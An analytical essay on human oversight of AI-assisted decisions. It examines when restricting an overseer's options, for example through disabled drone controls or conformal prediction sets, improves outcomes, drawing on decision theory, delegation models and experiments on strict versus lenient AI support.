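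A default determines what happens if the person doesn't choose anything else. Defaults can have large effects even though every option remains available. In one hospital study that Lewkowicz and colleagues review, an unplanned software change replaced the preselected blood count with a more detailed version of the test, and costs rose by an average of $293 a day. Doctors who noticed the change could still order the simpler test, which a restriction would have prevented.

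A designer can also add a delay, for example by making the overseer wait ten seconds before confirming an action. This removes the option only if the ten seconds matter, so whether a delay is a restriction depends on the emergency as well as the design. Suppose an overseer can shut down a system only by walking to another building, which takes twenty minutes. A developer who notices that a model's accuracy has declined over the past month can still use the shutdown, but someone watching a drone fly into trees cannot use it in time. A sensible rule is to count an action as available only if the overseer can make it take effect before the harm occurs.

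Cost is harder to classify than time. Suppose a factory overseer may halt the production line at any moment, but the company dismisses anyone who does so without finding a fault. Gaube and colleagues count economic and reputational costs, along with effort and company policy, among the things that determine whether an intervention is feasible, but Sterz and colleagues insist that an unattractive option is still a real one. It seems better to count the halt as an available option and the threat of dismissal as a deterrent, since an overseer who sees a worker about to be crushed can still press the button. But an employer can use such threats to prevent halts nearly as well as by disabling the button, and an inspector who checks only whether the button works will miss this.

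An overseer may also have an option without knowing about it. If the command for landing the drone at a particular location is in an unlabelled submenu, the overseer lacks epistemic access to it. Five minutes of training could fix that, but it wouldn't help if the command were greyed out.

Full automation restricts the overseer more than a menu with only one option does. A drone with only one enabled button still waits for the overseer to press it, whereas at level 7 or above the computer carries out the manoeuvre itself, so the drone can avoid a crash even if the overseer is asleep.

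### When a restricted menu is compatible with effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues hold that a human can usually reduce a risk reliably only if some available action averts it. This gives a minimum condition for any restriction. Let G(x) be the set of actions in A that would avert the risk in situation x. Then

if G(x) is not empty, C(x) ∩ G(x) must not be empty.

Whenever the overseer could have averted the risk with the full set of actions, the restricted set must include at least one action that averts it. The designer may remove every dangerous action and even some good ones. Meeting this condition preserves the overseer's causal power but doesn't guarantee the other three conditions for effective oversight.

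The drone experiment met this condition in its first nine emergencies, because participants could always select the action that would save the drone, even if only one button was enabled. In the tenth, as Faas and colleagues explain in *Don't blame me*, all six actions led to a crash. Participants would have been powerless even without the restriction, since G(x) was empty before any buttons were greyed out.

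A menu made up entirely of pseudo-options fails the test if the overseer could have averted the risk without the restriction. The number of buttons doesn't matter. If flying higher is the only way to avert the risk, a menu with only a "fly higher" button passes, even though a menu of the other five buttons fails.

Participants in the drone experiment, including those with one button, could also reject all the actions on offer. They did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues regard this option as probably a pseudo-choice, since the drone was already falling and rejecting everything could not resolve the emergency. Being able only to approve or reject is nearly useless in that situation. Rejection is a real option when doing nothing is safe. If an AI agent proposes to delete a database, for example, the overseer can save the data by rejecting the proposal.

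Faas and colleagues also argue that oversight would be ineffective if the AI left one suitable and one unsuitable action, and that it would then be unreasonable to hold the overseer responsible. This is too strong as a general claim. If the suitable action saves the drone and the unsuitable one crashes it, the overseer's choice decides the outcome, so the overseer clearly has causal power. Their conclusion is more plausible if the overseer cannot tell the two actions apart, but then the problem is the overseer's epistemic access. The unsuitable action may also be so obviously bad that nobody would consider it, which would make the choice trivial but still real.

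An overseer can also have many options that have little effect. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors could comment on anything the assistant had done wrong, but the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback first and used it to update the assistant only once. The feedback did eventually have an effect, so it was not quite a pseudo-option, but it came too late for a student whom the assistant had already misled. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, even after changes to the interface, and the researchers concluded that the problem was the oversight arrangement rather than the interface.

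The condition is hardest to satisfy because whoever sets the menu doesn't know everything about x. In Straitouri and colleagues' model, the system receives a representation of the situation that may leave things out. One of their examples is what a doctor learns by talking to a patient. Suppose that the drone's sensors detect an obstacle ahead but not the branches beside it, which the overseer has seen on the video. If the branches are on the right, only "fly left" will save the drone, and if they are on the left, only "fly right" will. The sensor readings are the same in both situations, so a fixed rule for turning readings into menus gives the same menu. A menu with only one action fails in at least one of the situations. To satisfy the condition in both, the menu has to contain "fly left" and "fly right", and the overseer has to choose between them.

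This also limits how well the overseer can do. If the menu contains a saving action in 95% of the emergencies where one exists, even a perfect overseer can save the drone in at most 95% of them. When the AI offers only one action and doing nothing means a crash, the overseer can be no more accurate than the AI. Such a menu passes the test when the AI picks correctly and fails when it misses a saving action that the overseer could have taken.

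## The argument for restriction when better information is not enough

In decision theory, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for a single decision-maker who reasons perfectly, and removing an option never raises it. An employer with such an overseer should give them all the available information and restrict none of their options. Anyone who argues for restriction therefore has to explain how real overseers differ from this ideal one.

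### Why an ideal overseer needs no limits

Suppose the drone has trees on one side, and the overseer has to steer it to the other. The overseer knows from the map that there is a 60% chance the trees are on the right. With no other information, the best choice is to fly left, which saves the drone 60% of the time. If the overseer also has a free sensor that correctly identifies the side with the trees 90% of the time, following it saves the drone 90% of the time.

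A poor sensor does no harm to an ideal overseer either. Following a sensor that is right only 55% of the time would save the drone 55% of the time, but always flying left saves it 60% of the time. The overseer can work out that the trees are probably on the right whatever the sensor indicates, so they keep flying left.

Philosophers usually credit the general result to the statistician I. J. Good, who published a three-page note on it in 1967. Let f(a, k) be the probability of receiving signal k multiplied by the expected value of action a given that signal. Then

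Σₖ maxₐ f(a, k) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ f(a, k).

On the left, the overseer sees the signal and then picks the best action for it. On the right, the overseer has to pick one action for all signals. Seeing the signal can't make the overseer worse off, because they could still pick the same action every time. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of this argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician, and in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) treats the argument as a simple case of David Blackwell's theorem on comparing sources of information.

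Removing options can't improve the best available action, because every action that remains was already available. If the designer disables "fly right", the overseer saves the drone at most 60% of the time, however good the sensor is.

### How real overseers differ

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out the assumptions behind Good's proof. Gathering the information must not change the situation, as it does when someone tests whether a match is dry by lighting it. The decision-maker must also be certain that they will update their beliefs correctly and then choose the best action.

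Real overseers often lack the attention or time for this, and information is less useful if reading it takes three of the seven seconds available. An overseer may also be unable to ignore bad information. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers a cautious decision-maker who judges each plan by its worst expected result under several probability estimates. Even information that takes no time or effort to obtain can harm this person if they have to act on it. An overseer who feels obliged to obey every alarm is in a similar position, and would save the drone less often with the 55% sensor than with no sensor.

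Self-control can fail as well. The economists Gul and Pesendorfer model a person who prefers a menu with only x to a menu with x and y, because y is tempting. An overseer starting a night shift might likewise want somebody to lock the button that silences the alarm for an hour, because they know they might press it by four in the morning.

Good's result also measures value by the decision-maker's own aims. If the company pays its overseer per delivery, better information may help the overseer take risks that the company would forbid.

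Finally, the source of the information may be dishonest or faulty. An ideal overseer discounts a source they know to be unreliable, so the danger comes from one that is less reliable than they think. If the overseer believes the sensor is right 90% of the time, but it is right only 40% of the time, they will follow it and save the drone in 40% of cases. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee also breaks down in strategic settings, where a person's actions change the probabilities of the states. This matters more if the source is an AI system that is good at persuasion. Restriction helps with a bad source only if the limit doesn't depend on the same source, because a model that reads the faulty sensor will grey out the wrong button.

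Giving an imperfect decision-maker fewer answers to choose from can raise accuracy, even if the most likely answer is removed. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, which are correct with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. When the first answer is correct, the expert guesses at random among the three. When either of the others is correct, the expert recognises it 60% of the time and otherwise picks the first. With all three answers available, the expert is right about 49% of the time. Removing the first answer raises accuracy to 60%, because the expert loses the 13 percentage points that came from guessing it but gains 24 points by no longer mistaking the other answers for it.

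The example also shows that a restriction can improve the average while guaranteeing errors in some cases. In 40% of cases the correct answer is missing from the menu, so the expert is bound to be wrong.

### Five premises and the objections to them

The argument for restriction usually concerns an option that is dangerous in most situations. Take "land immediately" for a drone above a busy street. Landing there could kill a pedestrian, but if the battery is on fire, it may be safer than flying on. The fire is an exception case, meaning a situation in which the normally dangerous option is the right one. Faas and colleagues don't set out the argument for restricting such options step by step. It needs five premises:

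1. The overseer will sometimes choose the dangerous option when it is wrong.
2. The best feasible cognitive support leaves some of these errors.
3. Each of these errors does much more harm than lacking the option in an exception case.
4. Exception cases are rare.
5. Whoever sets the limit identifies danger more reliably than the overseer does at the moment of choice.

If all five hold, disabling the option should reduce the expected harm.

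An employer can't dismiss the first premise by promising to hire better overseers, because even a good overseer may land a drone on a pedestrian. Someone who makes this mistake once in 1,000 decisions, on average, has a 63% chance of making it at least once in the next 1,000. A replacement will also face the same tedium that causes lapses. But the premise does require evidence about the particular option being restricted. If overseers never press "land immediately" wrongly, disabling it won't prevent any mistakes.

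The claim that some errors remain even with support is the one most likely to go out of date. A poor result with one alarm doesn't show that a better display would fail, so an employer who has tried only a cheap alarm can't claim to have reached the limits of feasible support. Experiments on cognitive support include successes as well as failures. Defenders of restriction can reply that more information does little for an overseer who has no time or attention to use it. De Toni and colleagues add that if an AI narrows down the answers and the expert may choose one outside its selection, good performance depends on the expert knowing when to do so, which is their main reason for forbidding such choices. The defenders' reply seems right for many current tools, but it justifies only a limit that the employer reviews regularly, since the next tool may be better.

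Accident records may exaggerate how much more harm comes from using an option wrongly than from lacking it. If an overseer lands a drone on a pedestrian, the log records which button they pressed, but if a burning drone flies on because that button was disabled, the accident looks like a battery fault. A company that learns from such logs will overestimate the option's danger and underestimate its value. However, the designer can make the option less necessary. The harm of lacking it depends on how much worse the best remaining action is, so if the drone can reach an empty roof in five seconds, losing "land immediately" may do little harm even in a fire.

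The rate of exceptions that matters is the rate among the decisions the overseer faces. Battery fires may be very rare among all minutes of flight, but they are much more common among calls to the overseer, because the drone calls only when something has gone wrong. Past records also don't include kinds of emergency that haven't happened yet, and a human overseer is there partly to deal with those. The best reply is to narrow the restriction. If the company disables "land immediately" only while the battery temperature is normal, most fires fall outside the restriction, but unforeseen emergencies remain a problem.

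The last premise is the hardest to establish. Someone writing a rule in an office can't see the street below the drone, and an AI model judging the scene may misread it. The drone experiment can't show whether a real model would be reliable enough, because its simulated AI never disabled an action that would have saved the drone. Even good predictions don't determine which menu is best. De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the set of answers with which an expert does best is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. With six buttons, a computer could compare all 63 possible menus, but the comparison would still depend on knowing what mistakes this overseer makes with each one.

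In defence of the premise, the overseer has seven seconds and may have just stopped daydreaming, while the person who writes the rule has months, accident records and colleagues. The rule-writer only needs to be better at recognising when one particular action is dangerous, not at flying the drone. The same person can even be in both positions, like the night-shift overseer who wants the silence button locked. But if the rule-writer were better at every part of the decision, the employer would have a reason to automate the decision completely.

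### How rare and how harmful

The premises don't include thresholds for how rare exception cases must be or how much worse the errors must be. An invented example makes the trade-off precise.

Suppose an overseer makes 10,000 decisions with "land immediately" on the menu, and 100 of them are exception cases. Let L be the harm of using the option wrongly and M the harm of not using it in an exception case, each measured against the best alternative. Without help, the overseer wrongly lands in 2% of the 9,900 ordinary cases, which is 198 times. They rightly land in 80 of the 100 exception cases and miss the other 20. The total harm is

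198L + 20M.

If cognitive support halves both kinds of error, the total falls to 99L + 10M. If the designer removes the option instead, the overseer can't use it wrongly but misses all 100 exception cases, for a total of 100M. Removal is better than support when 100M < 99L + 10M, which simplifies to M < 1.1L.

So removal can be the better choice here even if missing an exception case is slightly worse than a wrong landing, as long as exception cases are rare enough and errors are common enough. Under those conditions, the argument needs only a weaker version of its third premise.

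More generally, let q be the share of exception cases, e the rate at which the overseer uses the option when it is wrong, and h the rate at which they use it when it is right. Keeping the option causes an expected harm of (1 − q)eL + q(1 − h)M per decision, while removing it causes qM. Removal is therefore better when

(1 − q)eL > qhM.

The left side is the harm that removal prevents, and the right side is the harm it causes by blocking correct uses. Exception cases that the overseer would have missed anyway don't count against removal.

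Dividing both sides by qhL gives a form that is easier to interpret:

M / L < ((1 − q) / q) ÷ (h / e).

The first part of the right side is the odds against an exception case, here 99 to 1. The ratio h/e is how many times more likely the overseer is to use the option when doing so is right than when it is wrong. This ratio is 40 for the unaided overseer and 90 for the supported one, so the break-even values of M/L are about 2.5 and 1.1, respectively.

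High stakes alone therefore don't favour restriction. If the drone carried passengers instead of parcels, and L and M both became 1,000 times larger, the comparison would come out the same. Higher stakes favour restriction only if they increase the harm of wrong use by a larger factor than the harm of lacking the option. When both harms grow equally, higher stakes can still make restriction worth a fixed cost, such as the price of building it, but only if removing the option already reduces harm.

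Better support also narrows the range in which restriction is justified. With a display that led the overseer to land wrongly in only 0.2% of ordinary cases and rightly in 95% of exception cases, removal would be better only if M were below about 0.21L. An employer should therefore measure how the overseer performs with good support before deciding whether to disable anything.

A small error in the estimates can also change the conclusion. If there are 200 exception cases instead of 100, the supported overseer's break-even value falls from 1.1 to 0.54. An employer who thinks L and M are about equal would then be wrong to remove the option. Estimating q this accurately is hard when exception cases are rare, because there are few to count.

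Relying on averages can also mean missing a better policy. Suppose that the supported overseer makes half of the decisions by day, with a wrong-use rate of 0.2%, and half by night, with a rate of 1.8%, so the average is still 1%. Suppose also that exception cases are equally common and equally well recognised at both times. If M equals L, the total harm is 109L if the option is always kept, 100L if it is always removed, and about 65L if it is removed only at night.

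### Requiring a second person

The designer could also block the option unless two people agree to use it. If both have the same support and their errors are independent, they wrongly agree to use it in 0.01% of ordinary cases (1% × 1%), or 0.99 times in 9,900. In exception cases, both choose to land 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they miss 19 of the 100. The total is 0.99L + 19M. This is better than one supported overseer when M is below about 10.9L, and better than removing the option completely when M is above about 0.012L.

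How much a second person helps depends heavily on whether they judge independently. If the second person always copies the first, the pair does as well as one supported overseer but costs twice as much in salaries. If the second person copies the first in half the cases and judges independently in the rest, wrong landings rise from about 1 to about 50, while missed exception cases fall from 19 to 14.5.

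| Arrangement | Total harm | If M = 0.4L | If M = 2L | If M = 10L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unaided overseer | 198L + 20M | 206L | 238L | 398L |
| One supported overseer | 99L + 10M | 103L | 119L | 199L |
| Option removed | 100M | 40L | 200L | 1,000L |
| Two supported, independent errors | 0.99L + 19M | 9L | 39L | 191L |
| Two supported, half copying | 50L + 14.5M | 56L | 79L | 195L |

Two people can make the same mistake without copying each other, for example if they both read the same faulty altimeter. Cognitive support can make this worse. An AI recommendation might halve each person's errors but mislead both people in the same cases, and the second signature would then add little. A company that relies on two signatures should therefore have the second person decide before seeing the first person's choice and, if possible, give them a different source of information.

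### How limits affect the effort to learn

The calculation treats e and h as fixed, but an overseer who knows that some options are missing may put more or less effort into understanding the situation. Economists study a similar problem called delegation, in which a principal, such as the drone company, permits a set of decisions and an agent, such as the overseer, chooses from them.

*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) considers a well-informed agent who wants something different from the principal. If their preferences are similar enough, the principal does best to allow any decision within one unbroken range, as a speed limit does. Suppose that the best speed for the drone is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the overseer knows it exactly but prefers to fly 0.1 faster because the company pays per delivery. If the company's loss is the square of the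 difference between the actual speed and the best one, its best policy is to allow any speed up to 0.9, which reduces its expected loss by about 13% compared with no limit. If the overseer prefers to fly 0.3 faster, the best limit is 0.7, and the expected loss falls by 40%. Better information would not reduce the loss in either case, because the overseer already knows the best speed.

The incentives are different when the overseer shares the company's aims but has to make an effort to learn the facts. Their reward for learning is how much better they expect to do informed than ignorant. If a restriction leaves only one option, that reward is zero. Aghion and Tirole (1997) showed that unconstrained authority increases an agent's incentive to acquire information, so limiting that authority can reduce effort.

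But a limit can also increase effort. Szalay (2005) shows this with a small example in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, which can be adapted to drones. Suppose somebody needs a parcel at the west end, the middle or the east end of a street, with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. The company and the overseer each lose 4 if the drone delivers it one place away, and 16 if it delivers it two places away. The overseer can find the right place by checking the order, which takes effort worth c.

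An overseer who doesn't check will deliver to the middle, with an expected loss of 3. Checking reduces the loss to 0, so the overseer checks only if c is less than 3. Now suppose the company bans deliveries to the middle. An overseer who guesses one end has an expected loss of 7. One who checks has an expected loss of 1, because parcels for the middle go to the wrong place. Checking now reduces the expected loss by 6 instead of 3, so when c is between 3 and 6, the overseer checks only because of the ban. The company's expected loss then falls from 3 to 1. If the overseer's effort also counts, the two of them are better off overall only when c is less than 4.

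Removing options from a menu can make information more or less valuable, as *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) explains mathematically. Disabling "fly right" made the sensor worthless because an informed overseer would often fly right. Banning the middle of the street doubled the value of checking because the middle was mainly useful to someone who hadn't checked. Similarly, if a confused overseer presses "land immediately" in a panic, removing it may encourage them to study the route beforehand. But if only an overseer who has diagnosed a battery fire would use it, removing it makes the diagnosis less worthwhile.

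Szalay finds that such a ban works best on people who care moderately about the outcome, because those who care very little need an incentive too large to be worthwhile and those who care a great deal need none. The model leaves out career concerns, which may motivate an overseer more than the menu does. The model also suits work that leaves time for investigation, since no change to the menu will make an overseer learn much in seven seconds.

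An overseer may have different aims from the company and also need to make an effort to learn. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) finds that, if the bias is small enough, the best menu in this case combines a cap with a gap. The cap rules out the most biased decisions, and the gap rules out decisions close to the one the overseer would make without learning anything. For the drone company, this could mean setting a speed limit and also banning speeds close to the one an overseer would choose without checking the weather.

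These models are far from real oversight because they assume agents who calculate perfectly and never lose concentration. But they include an effect, harmful or beneficial, that the break-even condition leaves out. In the worked example, if M is 0.4L, removing the option reduces harm by 63L compared with support. If the overseer then becomes less attentive and makes 63 more errors of the same severity elsewhere in the 10,000 decisions, those errors cancel the entire reduction.

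### Withholding options and withholding information

A company can also steer an overseer by controlling what they know. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, choosing what to let an agent know and choosing what to let them do are mathematically equivalent problems. Decisions in one problem correspond to states of the world in the other, so a solution to either problem also gives a solution to its counterpart.

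The counterpart has different payoffs, however, so the two methods generally have different effects on the same overseer. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk illustrate this with an agent who wants to match a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the number is the drone's best speed. If the company reveals only whether it is above or below 1/3, the overseer flies at 2/3 or 1/6, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the company reveals the exact number but permits only those two speeds, the overseer picks the nearer one, which is 1/6 when the number is below 5/12 and 2/3 when it is above. So when the best speed is 0.4, the overseer flies at 2/3 if the company limits the information and at 1/6 if it limits the choice of speeds.

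The theorem also compares removing options with hiding facts, which is the opposite of cognitive support, so it gives no reason to think that a better display could replace a disabled button. In oversight, the overseer may also need the hidden facts for something else. For example, a company that conceals the wind speed to discourage fast flying also makes it harder for the overseer to tell why the alarm has sounded.

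## Experiments with AI support that informs or restricts

Whether removing options reduces errors depends on how people choose with and without them. A few experiments have measured this for menus selected by an AI model. Strict support requires the person to choose from the AI's menu. With lenient support, the person sees the same menu but can choose options outside it, so the support informs without restricting. Comparing the two shows the effect of enforcing a menu beyond that of showing it. Older experiments on automation provide a harder test because they include cases in which the support is wrong.

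### How an AI model can compute a menu

Most of the recent experiments use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's probabilities into a set of answers. The designer chooses an error rate, α, which is the share of cases in which the set may leave out the right answer. The method then has four steps:

1. Collect m calibration cases, which are cases with known right answers that the model did not train on.
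2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. In each new case, keep every answer for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

With 19 calibration cases and an α of 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, because (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 18. If that score is 0.85, the menu includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15.

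Suppose a model for the delivery drone gives "fly left" a 55% probability of being right, "fly higher" 25%, "land immediately" 12%, and the other three manoeuvres a combined 8%. Only the "fly left" and "fly higher" buttons are enabled for the overseer. In a clearer scene, where "fly left" has 97%, only that button is enabled. The overseer gets more options when the model is less certain, which is when human judgement is most likely to be useful.

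If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 are ranked together. The error rate holds because the score therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of falling at or below the threshold, which keeps the right answer on the menu. This is true even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A bad model produces long menus, but they still contain the right answer 90% of the time.

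However, that 90% is an average across conditions. The menus could contain the right manoeuvre 99% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog, as long as fog is fairly rare. The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets that the designer might have drawn. A threshold based on only 19 cases could easily give 84% or 96%, so a designer who needs a dependable rate has to collect many more cases.

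Under strict support, a person can be right only if the right answer is on the menu. Their accuracy is therefore

(1 − α) × a,

where a is how often they pick the right answer when the menu contains it. Take a person who is right 76% of the time alone and gets menus that contain the right answer 95% of the time. They gain from the menus only if a is above 0.76 / 0.95, or 80%. If the model alone is right 84.8% of the time, they beat the model only if a is above about 89%. Raising α shortens the menus and makes the choice easier, but it also creates more cases that the person is bound to get wrong.

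How much a shorter menu helps depends on which wrong answers it removes. Suppose that people who see a blurred photograph of a dog answer "dog" 70% of the time, "cat" 20% and "bear" 10%. If removing an answer leaves the proportions among the others unchanged, a menu of dog and cat raises their accuracy to 0.7 / 0.9, or 78%. A menu of dog and bear raises it to 0.7 / 0.8, or 88%, because it removes the more common wrong answer.

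Conformal prediction always keeps the model's top few answers, regardless of which answers people tend to confuse. De Toni and colleagues therefore propose building the menu one answer at a time, each time adding the answer that most improves the person's estimated accuracy. They tested this on simulated people whose mistakes followed those of real people looking at distorted photographs. Accuracy was 92.5% with their menus, 91.9% with conformal menus and 77.1% with no menu. On the most distorted photographs, the figures were 87.4%, 86.0% and 60.3%. Conformal prediction seems to lose little accuracy on this task, especially since the new algorithm was given the simulated people's exact pattern of mistakes, which a real designer could only estimate.

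### Showing the menu and enforcing it

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports what appears to be the only large experiment that compares strict with lenient support. In it, 2,751 people recruited online gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 distorted photographs, each showing something from one of 16 categories, such as a knife, a truck or a bear. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the image classifier that produced the menus was right 84.8% of the time.

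The researchers calibrated the classifier on 120 of the photographs. This allowed up to 120 different thresholds, and they collected answers for every menu these thresholds could produce. In the strict version, participants saw a multiple-choice question that listed only the answers on the menu. The lenient version added an "Other" option, which let them pick one of the remaining categories.

Strict support gave higher accuracy across the whole range of α values that performed competitively. The researchers show the difference in a graph but don't state its size. At high values of α the two versions converge because more menus are empty, and when a menu is empty, both versions let people choose from all 16 categories.

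It may seem odd that people do worse with more freedom, since those with lenient support can stay on the menu whenever they like. The reason is that the freedom helps only when the menu lacks the right answer, and it can do harm whenever the menu contains it. Let b be people's accuracy on menus that contain the right answer when they may also leave the menu, and let r be the share of the other cases in which they leave it and find the right answer. Lenient support is better when

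αr > (1 − α)(a − b).

Suppose α is 5% and r is 40%. Leaving the menu then rescues 2% of all cases. This gain disappears if accuracy on the other menus falls by 2.1 percentage points, for example from 90% to 87.9%. Even a person who recognised every faulty menu would rescue only 5% of all cases.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain their result by counting two kinds of answer under lenient support. Participants chose the right answer when the menu lacked it less often than they chose a wrong answer when the menu contained the right one. This comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of leaving the menu, because some of the wrong answers were presumably on the menu too, and strict support would not have prevented those. The overall result is better evidence, because if the participants in the two versions were equally able, the freedom to leave the menu must have lost more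 right answers than it gained. One likely reason is that photographs that mislead the classifier are often hard for people too.

The experiment tested only one kind of lenient support, which gave participants little information. They saw the classifier's selection but got no explanation, no probabilities and no warning that a particular menu might be wrong. They also had to select an extra option to reach the other categories, which may have discouraged some people from choosing them when they should have. A screen that listed all 16 categories and highlighted the likely ones might work better. The result therefore supports enforcing this menu over merely showing it, but the argument for restriction requires enforcement to work better than the best feasible cognitive support, and the experiment doesn't establish that.

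Although the paper calls its participants experts, they were members of the public with no special training in recognising blurred trucks. A specialist might be much better at noticing when the right answer is missing, which would raise r. The researchers acknowledge that they used only one task and one set of photographs, and say that tests with professionals such as doctors would be important but expensive (their own study cost £7,150). No replication or version with professionals seems to have appeared by October 2026.

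The closest evidence from professionals comes from a study of a Google tool that suggests possible skin conditions. Ayush Jain, David Way and others (2021) found that doctors and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in about one of every 8 to 10 cases. But the study compared using the tool with working unaided, so it can't show whether forcing clinicians to choose from the tool's list would have helped more.

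The participants were also not overseers in Baum and Laux's sense, because they labelled every photograph and no answer took effect without them. The experiment's results apply to the moment when an overseer has to choose an action, such as the seven seconds after the drone's alarm. They do not show whether a restricted menu makes people better or worse at watching the drone beforehand.

### Finding the right amount of choice

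The best value of α depends on the people who will use the menus, so a designer has to test different values on them. Trying all 120 thresholds equally often would require many answers and expose many people to bad menus. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez reduce the work with an assumption they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under this assumption, someone who picks the right answer from a menu of five would also have picked it from any shorter menu that contained it, and someone who fails on a menu that contains it would also have failed on any longer one.

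One answer therefore shows what would have happened with at least half of the thresholds still in question. The designer starts with the middle threshold, infers what the answer implies for the others, and continues with the middle of those that remain. After about seven answers, the designer has one observed or inferred result for each of the 120 thresholds. The designer repeats this procedure, dropping any threshold that is clearly worse than another.

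Nobody can test the assumption directly, because that would require seeing what the same person would have done with a different menu at the same moment. A weaker version held in the experiment, where people did better on average with shorter menus that contained the right answer, except on easy photographs. The researchers also scrambled the data to violate the assumption. Even when they did this for every photograph, one of their algorithms found a threshold with accuracy only 3.8% below the best.

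The method needs someone to establish the right answer after each decision. That is easy with photographs of bears, but often hard in oversight. If an overseer lands the drone, the company may never find out whether flying on would have been safe.

### The wildfire game

Each photograph is a separate problem, whereas an overseer may have to take a series of actions that affect one another. Straitouri and colleagues tested strict support in that setting with a wildfire game. In the experiment, 1,600 people played 16,000 games on a map of 100 tiles. After the player put out one tile, the fire could spread from the other burning tiles, more easily to tiles with dense trees. A burning tile that the player left alone burned out after three steps. The player's score was the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

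An AI agent trained on 150,000 simulated games rated every burning tile. The system rescaled the ratings so that the best tile had 1 and the worst had 0, and a tile was selectable only if its rating was within ε of 1. If four tiles have ratings of 1, 0.94, 0.7 and 0, an ε of 0.1 leaves two of them selectable and an ε of 0.5 leaves three.

Players did best with ε between 0.08 and 0.12, where the menus left out any tile rated more than about a tenth of the rating range below the top tile. The reward was minus the number of tiles that caught fire, with slightly less weight on later steps. With the best menus, players had an average reward 29.65% higher than people playing without restrictions, which means they lost roughly 30% fewer tiles. Their average reward was also 2.31% higher than that of the AI agent playing alone.

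The 2.31% is the more interesting figure because it is what the human added. The players and the AI both had the whole map, so the players must have been better at choosing among tiles that the AI rated almost equally. But this gain is small, and a fire service that cared only about saving trees could get nearly all of the benefit from the AI alone, without paying people to work with it.

The gain over the AI may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers tried about 40 values of ε and reported the results for the best ones. Choosing values after seeing the results favours those that did well partly by luck, though the difference from the AI was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

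The game had no lenient version, so the 30% gain can't be credited to restriction alone. Fading a tile prevents the player from selecting it, but also shows that the AI rates it poorly. A player who saw the same tiles faded but could still select them might have done nearly as well, or better. Only the photograph experiment separates the two effects.

The stakes were also low. The best 10% of players earned double pay, but mistakes in the game caused no real harm. The researchers call it a toy game and say they would have to account for safety and fairness before using the method in high-stakes work. Their system also used the same ε throughout a game. They suggest adjusting it to the situation, which would let a designer give people more freedom where the AI is known to be weak.

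### Right answers that the menu takes away

A restriction can raise a person's average accuracy and still do harm in some cases. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines counterfactual harm as occurring when a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. For example, a person working alone might get 760 of 1,000 cases right. A strict menu leaves out the right answer in 50 cases, including 30 that the person would have got right alone. In the other 950, they pick the right answer 90% of the time. The menu therefore raises their total to 855 but causes counterfactual harm in at least 30 cases.

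With the menu, the person gets 855 cases right, 95 more than without it. The menu prevents 125 errors but causes 30 others, so the rate of counterfactual harm is 3%. (This assumes that someone who would have been right alone is still right when a shorter menu contains the right answer.) These 30 cases correspond to the correct uses that removal blocks in the break-even condition for restriction.

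Under that assumption, a designer can estimate the harm before restricting anybody. People answer a set of cases with no menu, and the designer counts how often they were right while the proposed menu would have left out the right answer. To keep the expected harm below a chosen limit, the designer lengthens the menus until

(harmed cases + 1) / (all cases + 1) ≤ limit.

With 199 cases, a 5% limit allows the menus to spoil at most nine right answers, and a 1% limit allows only one.

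The estimate is much less precise without the strong assumption. If shorter menus help only on average, a menu could confuse some people who would have been right, as long as it helps at least as many others. In the example, the person working alone is wrong in 220 cases where the menu contains the right answer, so up to 220 cases could improve and up to 220 others could get worse. The harm could then be anywhere between 3% and 25%. The researchers' own bounds were often far apart too.

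They tested the method on the same kind of distorted photographs with five classifiers. Every setting that restricted choice caused some harm. The menus that gave the highest accuracy caused harm in more than 1% of cases, so a designer who insists on a 1% limit has to accept more errors overall.

The definition treats all errors as equally bad, which is reasonable for classifying photographs of dogs but not for medicine. In the example, the menu corrects 125 cases and causes errors in 30. If each new error does more than about 4.2 times as much damage as each correction prevents, the menu does more harm than good even though it improves accuracy. This could easily happen if the classifier gives rare diseases low probabilities and some of those diseases are deadly. A doctor who suspected one of them would then find it missing from the menu. The researchers list differences in consequences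 as a subject for future work and warn that the harm could fall unevenly on different demographic groups.

Strict support can be acceptable even if it causes some harm. Experiments on over-reliance suggest that advice can also turn right answers into wrong ones, and an employer should count those cases too.

### When conditions change or the support fails

All the guarantees for conformal menus assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. If a company calibrates its drone in a dry city and then moves it to a foggy one, menus meant to contain the right manoeuvre 95% of the time may contain it much less often. The buttons will look the same, so the overseer may not notice.

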